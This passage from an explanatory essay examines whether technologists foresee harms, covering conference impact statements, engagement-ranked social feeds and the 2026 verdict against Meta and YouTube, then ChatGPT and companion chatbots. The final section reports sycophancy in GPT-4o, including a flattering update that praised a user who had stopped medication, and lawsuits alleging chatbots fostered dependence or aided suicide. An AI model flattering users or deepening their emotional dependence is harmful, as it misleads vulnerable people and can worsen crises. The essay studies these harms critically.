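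At the same conference, Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel presented a method that later image generators built on. In their statement, they warned of fake pictures of prominent people made for political purposes. They did not mention fake sexual images of private individuals, though the company Deeptrace had already found in 2019 that 96% of deepfake videos online were pornographic.

Both papers predicted the general kind of misuse but missed a harm for which there was already good evidence. Two papers prove little, especially since anyone choosing them today knows that they turned out to matter. A proper test would take a random sample of statements and have judges who had not read them list the harms that each line of research later caused. It would also count the predicted harms that never occurred, because otherwise an author could score well by listing every possible harm.

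### The rules in 2026

NeurIPS dropped the separate statement after a year. The chairs of the 2021 conference said that authors wanted more guidance and more freedom in how they discussed their work's impacts, and introduced a checklist. One item was whether the paper discussed potential negative impacts. In 2021 that discussion counted towards the page limit, so it left less room for results. Ashurst and colleagues thought a single year, with little guidance, was too short to judge what the original rule could have achieved.

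NeurIPS still uses the checklist in its 2026 instructions. It asks authors whether they discuss both positive and negative impacts, and they answer yes, no or not applicable and justify the answer in one or two sentences. A "no" is not generally a reason to reject the paper, but leaving out the checklist is. NeurIPS also asks authors to consider harms that could arise when a system works as intended, when it is used as intended but gives wrong results, and when it is misused, deliberately or not.

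The guidelines also try to define how far ahead authors must look, asking them to point out a harm if there is "a direct path to any negative applications". Someone who improves the quality of an image generator can fairly be expected to mention deepfakes, but someone who finds a faster way to train all kinds of neural networks does not have to. This is a sensible limit on what to ask of one author, but it means that nobody has to discuss the effects of making all AI cheaper and more capable, which may well be larger than those of any one application.

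ICML has kept a separate statement, which does not count towards its eight-page limit. ICML's *Research Ethics* expects authors to make "a reasonable effort" to identify risks directly associated with their work. It exempts risks from "general-purpose methods being applied in unforeseeable or speculative ways", as ICML's *Publication Ethics* already did in 2025. Authors can't be expected to describe unforeseeable uses, but exempting speculative ones is a mistake, because somebody has already thought of them. The danger of CFCs was speculative in 1974 and turned out to be real.

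ICML also offers a stock sentence for papers whose consequences are the usual ones for machine learning. In it, authors state, roughly, that their work aims to advance the field and has many potential consequences for society, none of which they feel they must highlight. Hecht and colleagues had discouraged such boilerplate, though they thought it better than silence. The sentence may be accurate for a paper on the convergence of an algorithm, but a reader cannot tell whether the author considered the consequences and found nothing unusual or pasted it in without considering them.

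### What researchers say when asked

Few AI researchers seem to fully accept the users-alone claim. In 2022 Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed 480 researchers who work on language and AI. About 59% agreed that it is unethical to build and release a system that people can easily use to do harm. The rest disagreed or were unsure, and even those who agreed could differ over whether a particular system is easy to misuse. Only about a quarter agreed that ethical concerns mostly come down to the quality of the data and the accuracy of the model, so most respondents were closer on that point to Gebru's view than to the view she attributed to LeCun.

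Researchers are also more hopeful about AI than other people. In a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers that University College London published in 2025, 54% thought AI had more benefits than risks, compared with 13% of the British public in a separate poll. Three-quarters of the researchers nevertheless worried about disinformation. The gap is a reason to involve others in forecasting harm, but it does not show who is right, since researchers know more about the technology and also earn their living from it.

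Interviews help to explain why people who accept some responsibility in principle do little about it at work. David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers and found that they divide up responsibility the same way they divide up work. Software consists of modules. Other people can use a good module without knowing what is inside it, and its maker need not know what they use it for. Engineers who built one part therefore tended to think its social effects were the responsibility of whoever had supplied the data or whoever would build the product. LeCun's distinction between researchers and engineers follows the same pattern.

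Nobody could build a modern AI system without this arrangement. An engineer who writes a routine for compressing images cannot track how it is used in ten thousand products. But the arrangement deals with ethical problems only if somebody at the end of the chain checks for them and has the information to do so, and the person who deploys a model often knows less about its faults than the person who trained it. Widder and Nafus suggest, among other remedies, making it explicit who must check what when one module is handed to the next.

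Academic researchers describe somewhat different obstacles. Kimberly Do and colleagues interviewed 20 computer scientists, who generally agreed that anticipating unintended consequences is important but said they rarely do it. They had no established method, and their careers depended on publishing quickly. According to a summary of related research from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, researchers also have difficulty reaching people with different perspectives. They usually think about harm "in hindsight", for instance when a conference requires a statement, by which time it is too late to change the project.

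### Methods that people have tested

Stanford University tried asking earlier, when researchers applied for funding. Its Ethics and Society Review, which Michael Bernstein and colleagues described in 2021, required applicants for certain AI grants to describe their project's risks to society and how they would reduce them. A panel from several disciplines commented, and the university released the money only when the process was complete. The review fills a gap, because ordinary ethics boards at American universities protect a study's participants and do not usually consider its effects on everyone else.

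The panel reviewed 41 proposals in the first year. In a survey afterwards, 58% of the researchers said the review had influenced the design of their project, and all of them were willing to go through it again. This is more than anyone has shown for statements written at the end. However, the researchers were reporting on themselves to a university that funds them, and there was no comparison group of unreviewed projects. An influence on the design could also mean anything from a new paragraph to a different experiment.

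To help researchers think of harms, Rock Yuren Pang and colleagues built BLIP, which uses a language model to extract and summarise undesirable consequences of technology from online articles. In two small studies with 15 computer scientists in total, participants listed more consequences, and more varied ones, with BLIP than from memory or with an ordinary web search. Because BLIP draws on harms that have already happened, it is suited to identifying the repeated harms that Hecht and colleagues had in mind.

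Farsight, by Zijie Wang and colleagues, is a tool for developers who are still writing the instructions for an AI application. It shows them news reports of related failures and uses a language model to suggest possible uses, the people each use might affect and how it might harm them. In a study of 42 people who build AI prototypes, those who had used Farsight were better afterwards at identifying harms without it. This is encouraging because the tool seems to have taught them to identify harms themselves.

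Both tools date from 2024, and today's language models could surely produce longer and better lists. But these studies measured how many harms people could name, how varied they were, or how useful participants found the tool, not whether the listed harms were the ones that later happened or whether the developers changed anything. A model that suggests sixty harms for every project will usually include the right one, but it gives a busy team no reason to single it out.

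The case of PULSE suggests a more modest use for such a list, as a source of things to test. An obvious entry for any project on faces in 2020 would have been that the program might work differently for people of different races. That warning would have helped the Duke team only if one of them had then spent an afternoon running photographs through the model and checking the results, as internet users did within a day of the demo's release.

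## Facebook, Instagram and YouTube: ranking by engagement and the 2026 verdict

The Duke researchers released PULSE without checking how it treated different faces, whereas Facebook's staff tested their product constantly, and some of them wrote down its problems. Much of what they wrote concerned the *feed*, the list of posts a user sees on opening the app. A user's friends, groups and pages may produce far more posts in a day than anyone would read, so a program ranks them. Meta's Facebook and Instagram and Google's YouTube rank posts largely by predicted *engagement*, meaning how users respond to a post, such as by liking it, commenting on it or watching to the end.

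### How a ranked feed works

For each post a user might see, a model trained on past behaviour estimates the probability that this user will take each of several actions. The program multiplies each probability by a weight, adds the results and sorts the posts by their totals:

score = w(like) × P(like) + w(comment) × P(comment) + w(share) × P(share) + …

Machine learning supplies the probabilities, but people at the company choose the weights. Suppose a user could see either a friend's holiday photo or an angry political post, and leave shares out for simplicity:

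| | Holiday photo | Political post |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 20% | 5% |
| Chance of a comment | 1% | 4% |
| Chance of an angry reaction | 0% | 3% |
| Score if a like counts 1, a comment 2, anger 1 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Score if a like counts 1, a comment 10, anger 1 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Score if a like counts 1, a comment 2, anger 5 | 0.22 | 0.28 |

With the first set of weights, the photo ranks highest. Raising the weight on comments from 2 to 10 puts the political post on top, and so does raising only the weight on angry reactions from 1 to 5. The user's predicted behaviour is the same in all three cases.

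A company may give an action a high weight because the action is rare, rather than because the company values it. Twitter, now X, published its ranking code in 2023, with a weight of 0.5 for a like, 13.5 for a reply and minus 369 for reporting a post. According to the notes published with the code, engineers originally set the weights so that each action would contribute about equally to the average score. Replies are much rarer than likes, so they needed a higher weight. But someone had to decide that replies should count as much as likes overall.

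### Facebook's change of weights in 2018

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the feed would favour "meaningful social interactions". He cited research suggesting that contact with friends is good for people's well-being while passive scrolling may not be, and he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. In 2021 Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz of the Wall Street Journal reported the new weights from internal documents. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare five, and a "significant" comment 30. If all the comments in the example above were significant, the political post would score 1.40 under these weights and the photo 0.50. The documents also showed a commercial motive. Users had been commenting and posting less, and staff worried that they might eventually leave.

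Facebook had already counted emoji reactions, including the angry face, five times as much as likes since 2017. Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus of the Washington Post found that a staff member had warned at the time that favouring controversial posts might let in more spam, abuse and clickbait, and that a colleague had replied, "It's possible." After the 2018 change, the company's researchers wrote that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. Political parties in Europe also complained, and one Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had moved its posts from half negative to 80% negative. That estimate may be self-serving, since the party had a reason to blame Facebook for its own negative campaigning. In 2019, Facebook's own data scientists confirmed that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to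 contain misinformation.

Facebook reduced the weight its ranking gave to the anger reaction in stages and set it to zero in September 2020. Users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and were as active as before. The company had also removed part of the formula for posts about politics and health that spring. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg did not want to extend that change to other subjects if it would materially reduce meaningful interactions. A company spokesman told the Journal that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions. That is surely true, but few of the staff who raised concerns had claimed that it was the source.

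The 2017 exchange is weak evidence that Facebook foresaw the harm, because almost any harm can be called possible. The 2019 measurements are much stronger evidence. The Collingridge dilemma does not excuse the delay, because the company already knew about the harm and an engineer can change a ranking weight in minutes. The company hesitated because a change might reduce engagement.

Zuckerberg's announcement is also hard to reconcile with the value-neutrality thesis. By his account, the company gave comments a high weight to bring friends closer together and improve their well-being. If so, the company deliberately embedded a value in the feed, even if the weights were a poor way to promote it.

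### Do people choose what they see?

Engineers often defend ranking by saying that it gives people what they choose. The model learns from each user's behaviour, so someone who never comments on politics will see few political posts. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, made this case in a 2021 essay subtitled "It Takes Two to Tango". At the Los Angeles trial in 2026, Zuckerberg asked why people would "keep using the product" if they were not having a good experience, as Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) reports.

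There is some evidence for this defence. In a 2018 test that the journalist Alex Kantrowitz later described, Facebook turned off ranking for a small share of users, and those users hid 50% more posts. In 2015, three Facebook researchers, Eytan Bakshy, Solomon Messing and Lada Adamic, studied what kept 10.1 million users from reading news that suited the other political side. Ranking reduced conservatives' exposure to such news by about 5%, and their own choices about what to click reduced it by a further 17%. For liberals, however, the reductions were 8% from ranking and 6% from clicking.

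But people can engage with a post without being glad they saw it. In 2023, Smitha Milli and colleagues asked 806 Twitter users to rate posts that the site's ranking had chosen for them and posts they would have seen in a chronological feed. Among political posts, 62% of the ranked ones expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility to the other side, compared with 52% and 38% of the chronological ones. Users slightly preferred the ranked posts overall, but not the ranked political posts.

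The defence also applies only to the probabilities in the formula, which may reflect what a user tends to do. The weights do not reflect this, since in the example above different weights give the same user two different feeds. A company could instead give weight to users' answers to surveys asking whether a post was worth their time. Facebook has used such surveys, so its engineers evidently knew that clicks and satisfaction can differ.

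### Experiments on ranking

One alternative is to show posts in chronological order. During the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and other academics working with Meta tested this on more than 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users who had agreed to take part. They switched a random portion of each group to a chronological feed for three months and left the rest on the ranked one. The results, published in Science in 2023, showed that people on the chronological feed spent much less time on the apps. On Facebook they saw about half as much uncivil content but over two-thirds more content from untrustworthy sources. The change had no significant effect on how polarised they were or how much they knew about politics.

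In a companion experiment in Nature, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues randomly assigned some of 23,377 Facebook users to see fewer posts from politically like-minded sources. Such posts made up 36% of what this group saw, compared with 54% for the other users. The researchers found no measurable change in any of eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party and belief in false claims. The experiment was large enough to rule out effects of more than about 0.12 standard deviations.

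These are good reasons to doubt that ranking alone polarised the United States, but they do not show that it has no political effect. Three months is short compared with the years participants had already spent on Facebook. In 2024 Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues also found that Meta had made emergency changes to its ordinary feed around the election that reduced the spread of untrustworthy news. Users who kept the ranked feed were therefore seeing less of this news than usual.

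Two later experiments on X did find effects. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues ran one without the company's help and published it in Science in November 2025. Their 1,256 participants installed a browser extension that used a language model to identify posts expressing hostility to political opponents or to democratic norms, and moved those posts down or up the feed. After ten days, people who saw fewer such posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt about two points colder. The effect is small, and nobody knows how long it lasts, but it came from reordering posts that X was already showing people.

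Germain Gauthier and colleagues tested X's ranking in 2023 and published the results in Nature in February 2026. They assigned 4,965 American users to the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one made them 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans emphasise, such as crime and immigration, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. It did not change which party they supported or how much they disliked the other one. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect.

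The ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them and seeing their posts after the ranking was turned off. This may help explain the 2020 results, because the Meta experiments only removed ranking for people who were used to it. If ranking has already changed whom people follow, turning it off cannot show what effect it had. X's ranking program in 2023 also differed from Facebook's in 2020, so the size of the effect on one site doesn't reliably predict its size on the other.

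All of these experiments measured the politics of adults, so they provide little evidence about whether such apps harm children's mental health, which was the question in Los Angeles.

### Kaley's case

The plaintiff, known in court as K.G.M. or Kaley, was 20 at the time of the trial. She said she began using YouTube at six and was on social media "all day long" as a child. *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reports that she joined Instagram at nine, while Michigan Public reports eleven, both below Instagram's minimum age of 13. She testified that she withdrew from friends and family, ran to the school bathroom to check her likes, and developed depression and a distorted view of her body. She blamed infinite scroll, constant notifications, autoplay, algorithmic recommendations and beauty filters, according to Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Verdicts Against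 Meta and YouTube Signal New Era*. She had also sued TikTok and Snap, the owner of Snapchat, but both settled before the trial.

Her claims rested on negligence. People and companies have a *duty* to take reasonable care not to hurt others. A harm is *foreseeable* in law if a reasonable company in the same position would have expected that general kind of harm. *Negligent design* means failing to take reasonable care in building or running a product. *Failure to warn* means not telling users about a danger that the company knew of, or should have known of, and that users would not recognise. A company that gives a clear warning might therefore defeat the failure-to-warn claim and still lose on negligent design.

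The plaintiff also had to show that the negligence was a "substantial factor" in her harm, though not its only cause. The companies concentrated on this requirement, pointing to records of emotional and physical abuse at home. Meta said that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause of her problems. According to Google's data, she had watched YouTube Shorts, its endless feed of brief videos, for an average of about one minute a day.

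Her lawyers showed the jury internal Meta documents. According to one, which Michigan Public quotes, Meta had to attract children as "tweens" if it wanted to "win big with teens". Another reported that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing apps. By themselves, these documents prove that Meta wanted young users and knew it had some below its own age limit, but not that it expected to harm them. Still, a company that measures how often 11-year-olds return to its app cannot call their use of it an unforeseeable misuse. The law firm Crowell & Moring adds that the jury saw evidence of executives discussing the products' addictive effects on children, which bears more directly on whether Meta foresaw the harm.

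### Design, content and Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 gives American websites a defence that makers of cars and toasters lack. Under it, an online service is not treated as the publisher of what its users post. If a user libels somebody on Facebook, the victim can sue the user but generally not Facebook. Courts have read the law broadly, and for decades it stopped most suits over social media before they reached a jury.

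Kaley's lawyers avoided Section 230 by suing over how the companies had built the apps, not what people had posted on them. They had a precedent in *Lemmon v. Snap*, which R Street Institute's *What K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms Means for Liability and Free Speech* describes. Snapchat offered a filter that displayed a user's speed on a photo, and a reward system that encouraged people to share such pictures. A federal appeals court allowed a suit claiming that these features foreseeably encouraged dangerous driving, because the duty to design a reasonably safe product was separate from publishing other people's posts.

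Judge Carolyn Kuhl accepted a similar distinction in 2023 and applied it at the trial. She told jurors to disregard the content of the posts and videos Kaley had seen. They could hold the companies liable only for harm from "a feature or activity" in the platforms' design or operation, according to an instruction quoted in the American Enterprise Institute's *Why the Feel-Good K.G.M. Social Media Verdict Is Troubling*. The think tank's article objects that this treats services that carry protected speech as if they were defective goods.

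The objection has some merit, because hardly anyone would scroll for hours through posts that bored them. But features and content can both contribute to the same harm. A video that starts automatically will keep some viewers watching longer than the same video would if they had to press play, and an experiment could measure the difference.

Ranking is harder to classify than autoplay because its purpose is to select content. American appeals courts have disagreed about whether Section 230 protects it. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), one court held that the law protects a site that recommends users' posts. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), another held that it did not protect TikTok's recommendations because they were the company's own expression. Technology companies have themselves argued that their feeds are their own expression when seeking the First Amendment's protection for free speech.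 In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court largely agreed where a company enforces its own content standards, but did not decide whether the same applies to a feed that responds only to what users do. A company that says its ranking only reflects users' choices may therefore weaken its claim that the ranking is its own expression.

### The verdict and the settlement with the states

On 25 March 2026, its ninth day of deliberation, the jury found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent and had failed to warn of the danger. At least nine of the 12 jurors had to agree on each claim. Daily Journal's *Punitive damages awarded after Meta, YouTube negligence verdict* (2026) reports votes of 10 to 2 on negligent design, foreseeability and harm, and 9 to 3 on the damages and how to divide them. The jury awarded Kaley $3 million in compensation and assigned 70% of the responsibility to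 Meta and 30% to YouTube. After finding that both companies had acted with malice, oppression or fraud, it added $3 million in punitive damages, divided in the same proportions. Meta's total came to $4.2 million and YouTube's to $1.8 million.

Meta replied that teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". Google said the case misunderstood YouTube, which it called a responsibly built streaming platform and not a social media site. Both asked Judge Kuhl to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. She refused in June. In her ruling, quoted in MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, she found substantial evidence that Meta's design features had caused the harm "regardless of the content that was ultimately viewed or shared". Meta filed a notice of appeal on 7 July and YouTube followed on 13 July, according to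 ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

The damages were tiny for companies of this size, but the case was a test for about 2,000 others. Meta also faced a federal suit by a large group of states, which accused it of designing features that drive compulsive use by children and misleading the public about the risks. Meta asked a federal appeals court to stop that trial. Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins* reports that the court dismissed the appeal on 10 August, ruling that Section 230 can be a defence against liability but does not give a company immunity from being sued. The court did not decide whether Section 230 covers claims about addictive design. *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (Cope, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights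 group, argues that platforms will now have to fight long and costly suits before a court dismisses them. Such suits are harder for a small forum to afford than for Meta.

The trial opened in Oakland on 18 August, and Meta settled eight days later. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) puts the payment at about $18 billion over ten years, while the states announced up to about $17 billion. By Meta's figures, about $5.3 billion of the payment depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar protections and paying matching sums. Meta argues that teenagers who meet a limit on one app move to another. This argument resembles David Morrow's example of an overfished sea, where one fisherman who holds back saves very few fish, but it also suits Meta, which would like its rivals to bear the same costs.

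The judge had approved the agreement by the next day. Users under 18 now have a default limit of two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram, and most features are blocked for them between midnight and 6 a.m. Only a parent can lift these restrictions. Meta will hide like counts from these users and let them turn off autoplay. They can also choose a non-personalised feed, and their parents can require it. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) adds that an independent auditor will check compliance.

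Ranking by engagement therefore remains the default for teenagers, and neither Meta's list of changes nor the state's includes an end to infinite scroll. The settlement limits how long a child can spend on the feed but does not change what the feed is built to do. It does not end the suits by individuals and school districts, and because it came so early in the trial, no jury decided whether the states' accusations were true.

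### What the finding of foreseeability proves

On Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026), the jurors had to decide whether Meta knew, or should "reasonably have known", that Instagram's design or operation was dangerous or likely to be dangerous when a minor used it in a reasonably foreseeable way. A juror could answer yes while believing that nobody at Meta had foreseen the danger. News reports that the jury found the companies "knew" therefore go further than the jury's answer to this question. The finding of malice, oppression or fraud comes closer to a finding of knowledge, because malice under California law requires at least a conscious disregard for other people's safety.

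The jury's answer also does not single out any feature. The question on the form covered design or operation as a whole, so some jurors may have been thinking of notifications and others of beauty filters. The answer therefore does not show whether they would have found a feed ranked by engagement negligent on its own. The jurors also did not consider the effects on politics and misinformation that had worried Facebook's staff, and a company that could foresee one harm from its ranking might not have been able to foresee another.

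Jurors in a civil case mostly have to decide what is more likely than not, and these jurors decided it about one person, so their verdict does not establish scientifically that social media causes depression. The companies deny that anyone has proved this. The jurors also judged the companies' foresight after weeks of hearing about a young woman's suffering, so hindsight bias may have affected them. If an appeals court overturns the verdict because of Section 230, the ruling will be about who may be sued for what, and will not show that the harm was unforeseeable.

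Ten of the 12 jurors, after weeks of evidence from both sides, rejected the argument that responsibility lay only with a child, her family and whoever made the posts she saw. Under the law of negligence, they had to consider only what the maker did and what it should have expected, not whether Instagram contains values. Meta's internal documents are better evidence of foresight than the verdict, because its staff wrote them before anyone knew how a trial would end. People who can read whole memos and the replies to them can use this evidence better than those who see only the sentences a lawyer picked out for a jury.

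## ChatGPT and companion chatbots: harms their makers had been warned of

OpenAI itself published much of the evidence about what it foresaw with ChatGPT, whereas most of the evidence about what Meta foresaw comes from documents Meta did not mean to publish. In August 2024 OpenAI wrote that people might become emotionally dependent on its new model, GPT-4o. Eight months later Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had confided in ChatGPT, died by suicide. His parents were the first to sue OpenAI over such a death. Families have also sued the makers of *companion chatbots*, which play a friend, a partner or a fictional character. The companies deny that their chatbots caused these deaths.

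### The warnings before 2025

People confided in the chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s, and researchers warned about language models before ChatGPT existed. In December 2021, Laura Weidinger and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind wrote that users who see a chatbot as human-like may trust it too much and tell it things they would otherwise keep private. In March 2023, the Belgian newspaper La Libre reported that a man had killed himself after six weeks of discussing his climate fears with a chatbot on an app called Chai. His widow blamed the chatbot. One case could not prove her right, but it gave every company with a similar product a reason to investigate the danger.

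OpenAI gave its own warning in the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), a report on the model's abilities and risks. In early tests, users spoke to the model as if they had formed a bond with it, for example saying "This is our last day together." OpenAI thought these remarks harmless but wanted to know what would happen over longer periods. It suggested that a chatbot might reduce people's need for human company, which could help lonely people but might also affect healthy relationships. It added that a model that remembers details about its users and completes tasks for them could make them dependent on it.

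OpenAI gave this risk less attention than others in the same document. It had built a safeguard to stop the model from imitating people's voices without permission, and it reported that the safeguard caught every meaningful deviation from the approved voices in its tests. It described no safeguard against emotional reliance and no measurement of it, only an intention to study it further. It did so with the MIT Media Lab and published the results in March 2025. The passage on reliance does not mention suicide or delusions. OpenAI had foreseen that users would become attached to the model, but it had not publicly connected attachment with the worst harms that families later alleged.

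### How training on approval produces flattery

A model is *sycophantic* if it tells people what they want to hear. Developers can cause this unintentionally when they train a model further on human judgements. This training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answer that score highly. The score usually combines several *reward signals*, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

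Suppose a user writes that he is about to put his savings into an invention he has never tested. The model could answer frankly or flatter him. In a simplified system with two signals, the score is

score = quality + *w* × approval

where approval is the chance that the user will click the thumbs-up button, and *w* is the weight the developer gives it.

| | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
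| Quality | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Chance of a thumbs-up | 50% | 90% |
| Score if *w* = 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| Score if *w* = 1 | 1.30 | 1.50 |

Once *w* rises above 0.5, training favours flattery, even though the quality signal still scores the frank answer higher. The quality signal may also reward flattery, because it often comes from people's judgements as well. In October 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic examined data in which people had compared pairs of answers. People tended to prefer an answer that matched the user's views, and they sometimes chose a well-written flattering answer over a correct one.

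Eighteen months later, on 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o conspicuously flattering. In one widely shared exchange, a user said they had stopped taking their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and the model congratulated them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal that had been "holding sycophancy in check". This was an early assessment, so the ratings may not have been the main cause.

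OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it in advance seemed to like it. Their approval was weak reassurance, however, because the model had been trained partly to be liked. The company also had experts talk to each new model, and some said this one felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the users' response, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

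OpenAI does not say how often its testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out well, so nobody outside the company can tell how much their comments should have counted, even if their unease looks like a clear signal in hindsight. The lack of a test for sycophancy is easier to judge. The fault was foreseeable in April 2025, because OpenAI's written principles discouraged sycophancy and its staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o "for a while", yet the company had no test for it that an update had to pass before release. Its safety tests mostly covered harm by malicious users, and its research on emotional reliance had not yet become part of the release process.

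OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April and finished in about a day. Removing GPT-4o itself took much longer. When the company replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, some users wrote that they had lost a friend. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, and it did not remove the model from ChatGPT until February 2026. This resembles the Collingridge dilemma, since the emotional reliance that OpenAI had wanted to study was by then making the model harder to withdraw.

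### How many users are at risk

In October 2025 the company published its first estimates of how many people show signs of a crisis while using ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives them as shares of the people who use it in a given week. TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025) puts that total at more than 800 million, which gives these minimum numbers:

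| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people appear in more than one row. The estimates are also uncertain because detecting rare events produces many false alarms. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 users are in crisis, and a detector finds 8 of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, or about 10 people. More than half of the 18 people it flags would not be in crisis.

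About 5% of American adults report having seriously thought about suicide in the past year, so any service with hundreds of millions of users will have many who are suicidal. The figures therefore do not show that ChatGPT harmed anyone, but they do indicate how often the quality of a chatbot's answer might matter. If the model handled 99% of these conversations well, it would still fail about 12,000 people with signs of suicidal planning every week.

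Shortly before it published the estimates, OpenAI had changed its default model with help from more than 170 clinicians. On difficult conversations about mental health, suicide and emotional reliance, clinicians judged that the new GPT-5 gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o, though they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. In an automated test on difficult mental-health conversations, the new version met standards OpenAI had written itself in 92% of cases, compared with 27% for the version of August 2025. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the company built such tests around cases its existing models handled badly, so the 27% does not describe ordinary conversations. Still, such a large improvement in about ten weeks suggests that better answers had been possible for some time. OpenAI also added emotional reliance to its standard safety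 tests for future models, fourteen months after it had described the risk.

### What studies of users have found

OpenAI's study with MIT assigned 981 adults to use ChatGPT for four weeks. The researchers randomly varied whether participants typed or spoke to it, and whether they discussed personal matters, practical ones or anything they liked. These differences had mostly small and mixed effects. People who used ChatGPT more each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use instead of the reverse. The study also had no group that went without a chatbot. A companion analysis of millions of conversations found that emotional use was rare overall and concentrated among a small group of heavy users, so an average across all users would obscure it.

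The evidence that flattery does harm is stronger. In October 2025 Myra Cheng and colleagues reported that 11 language models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or hurting someone. In experiments with 1,604 people, those who received flattering answers about a quarrel became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also rated these answers as better and were more inclined to use the model again. A developer who trains a model on users' approval is therefore likely to reward these harmful answers.

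Chatbots can also help. Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to a companion chatbot relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person, and better than watching videos, though they followed people for only a week. Bethanie Maples and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, and 3% volunteered that it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. The survey had no comparison group, and it may have missed people who stopped using the app because it harmed them. Trials of therapy chatbots have also found benefits, but clinicians designed and supervised those programs.

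None of these studies could show whether chatbots cause suicides. A trial with a thousand participants will almost certainly miss a harm that affects one user in 100,000, and no researcher could ethically expose suicidal people to a chatbot suspected of encouraging suicide. The courts therefore have to rely mainly on records of individual conversations.

### Garcia and the question of what a chatbot is

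Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, the maker of the companion service Character.AI, along with its founders and their former employer, Google. She alleged that he had become dependent on a chatbot that played a character from *Game of Thrones*, that it had drawn him into sexual conversations, and that it had failed to help when he talked about suicide.

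Garcia relied partly on strict product liability, under which a maker is liable for injuries caused by a defective product even if it took reasonable precautions. This rule applies only to products. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. She treated Character.AI as a product insofar as Garcia complained about the app's design and not about ideas expressed in it. She was also not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment.

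The ruling only allowed the case to continue. No jury heard the case, because the companies agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. By then, Character.AI had stopped offering open-ended conversations to users under 18.

### Raine and the misuse defence

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025. They allege that their son began using ChatGPT for schoolwork and came to confide in it, and that it discouraged him from turning to his family and helped him plan his death. According to their complaint, OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but the company never ended the conversations or alerted anyone. Adam died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the flattering update, so the complaint concerns an earlier version of GPT-4o.

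On the day they sued, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledged that safeguards could break down in long conversations, and that the company's filters had sometimes underestimated how serious a message was and let through content they should have blocked. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that a week later the company said it was beginning to send conversations with signs of acute distress to a model that followed its safety rules more consistently.

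In its formal answer that November, OpenAI denied responsibility for Adam's death. It argued that, to the extent that anything could be called the cause, his own "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT had contributed. The company's terms barred people under 18 from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent, and barred everyone from using it for suicide or self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. OpenAI added that ChatGPT had directed Adam to sources of help more than 100 times and that he had thought about suicide for years before he started using it.

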